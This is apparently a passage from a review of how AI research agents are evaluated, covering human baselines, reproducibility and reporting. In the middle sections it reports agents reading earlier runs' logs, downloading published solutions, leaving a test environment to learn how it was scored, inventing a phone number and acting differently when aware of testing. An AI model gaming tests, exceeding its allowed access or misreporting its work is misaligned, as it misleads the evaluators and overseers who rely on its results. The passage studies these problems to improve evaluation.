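The choice of human baseline also affects how a model compares. TasteVal uses the best expert attempt. If every expert and model score came from the same distribution, the better of two expert attempts would beat a given model run two times out of three, and the best of three would beat it three times out of four. This baseline makes it harder for a model to look superhuman by luck, but a model that narrowly loses to it could still be as good as a typical expert.

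How people are paid can also change the result, though studies rarely test this. Someone paid by the hour has little reason to hurry, and someone paid a fixed fee may stop as soon as the work is acceptable. A researcher working on their own idea may put in far more effort than either.

Human baselines also go out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, still has to rely on one-off comparisons using models from 2024 and 2025, including the one in PaperBench. If the people in a comparison may use AI assistants, rerunning only the agents would no longer be fair, because the people's assistants have improved too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose randomised trials that compare people and AI on the same research tasks. These trials would provide much better evidence, but Chan and colleagues say they would take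 significantly more effort than ordinary tests.

### Agents use whatever they can reach

ARIA's simulated worlds have invented laws of physics, genetics and other sciences, so an agent can't rely on its knowledge of the real world. It has to run experiments to discover about five hidden rules per world. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing all the experiments themselves. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old results are useful evidence and a scientist would want to see them. But the runs were no longer independent, and later agents could score higher without reasoning any better. ARIA has since isolated each run from the others.

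Isolated agents can still learn from earlier work. In a second test, on designing materials, ARIA let some agents pass on general advice, such as rechecking promising measurements, and used software to remove exact settings from their notes. Sharing advice deliberately, rather than letting agents come across earlier work by accident, makes it possible to measure the effect of memory.

Agents with web access can also find a published solution instead of working out their own. When Liu and Han first ran their coding tasks with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. Agents have also left a test environment to find out how the test was scored. Restricting access prevents some of this but makes a test less like ordinary research, where people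 are supposed to read what others have done.

An agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, partly because capable models can often work it out from clues. They argue that this matters less for tests of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That argument is convincing for successes, but less so for how often an agent asks for help, takes shortcuts or files a false report, which a person needs to know before leaving it unsupervised. The phone number that the agent invented in that run may be an example.

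### Open tasks or repeatable scores

The tests that most resemble real projects are the hardest to repeat. A benchmark gives every agent the same task in the same environment, so its scores are comparable. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on any task precise enough to be scored automatically. Benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when an agent fails because it can't pass a website's check for human users. In an open test, a person can remove that obstacle and let the agent continue.

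Results from open tests are hard to compare because the conditions change. Apple's reviewers and rules change, and the web contains more each year, including descriptions of earlier tests. An agent that publishes an app in 2027 may therefore have had an easier task than the one that did so in 2026. Results can also vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents, so a handful of open tests can't produce a reliable ranking.

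Several designs try to combine open-ended work with measurable results. A shadow evaluation can be repeated with a new unpublished paper, though a better result might only mean that the new question was easier. Lee and colleagues fix the research direction and the conditions for success but leave the method open. ARIA's worlds leave the whole search to the agent but have exact answers, which makes scoring simple. However, ARIA's score counts the real rules an agent finds and deducts nothing for false ones, so an agent that reports three real rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that reports only the three real ones, even though that difference could be decisive for a prototype.

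### Proposals for better reporting

Better reports would make existing tests easier to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open tests and found that almost all lacked a clear statement of what they measured, a record of human interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and ability. They recommend supplying all four, monitoring agents live and doing dry runs first. A record of interventions should include when and how each one happened and why it was needed, so that readers can decide for themselves what counts as help.

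Other proposals deal with the test setup. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of success against the amount of computing used, since a single score can't show whether the agent was still improving when it hit the limit. Vats and Golev ask for a full description of the scaffold, including its token use and delays. Liu and Han want any comparison of scaffolds to include a repeat run of the same scaffold. These requests are modest, and most evaluators already have the data. But they wouldn't reveal discarded runs, so a report should also give the number of runs started.

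Inside companies, the main problem is seeing what work people still do, rather than scoring tests. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often it undermines its developers' instructions or safeguards. Companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined across the industry. Data on researchers' time would be especially useful for judging autonomy. If agents finish more tasks without help but researchers spend more hours checking the results, some of the human work has just moved to checking, which the success rate doesn't measure.
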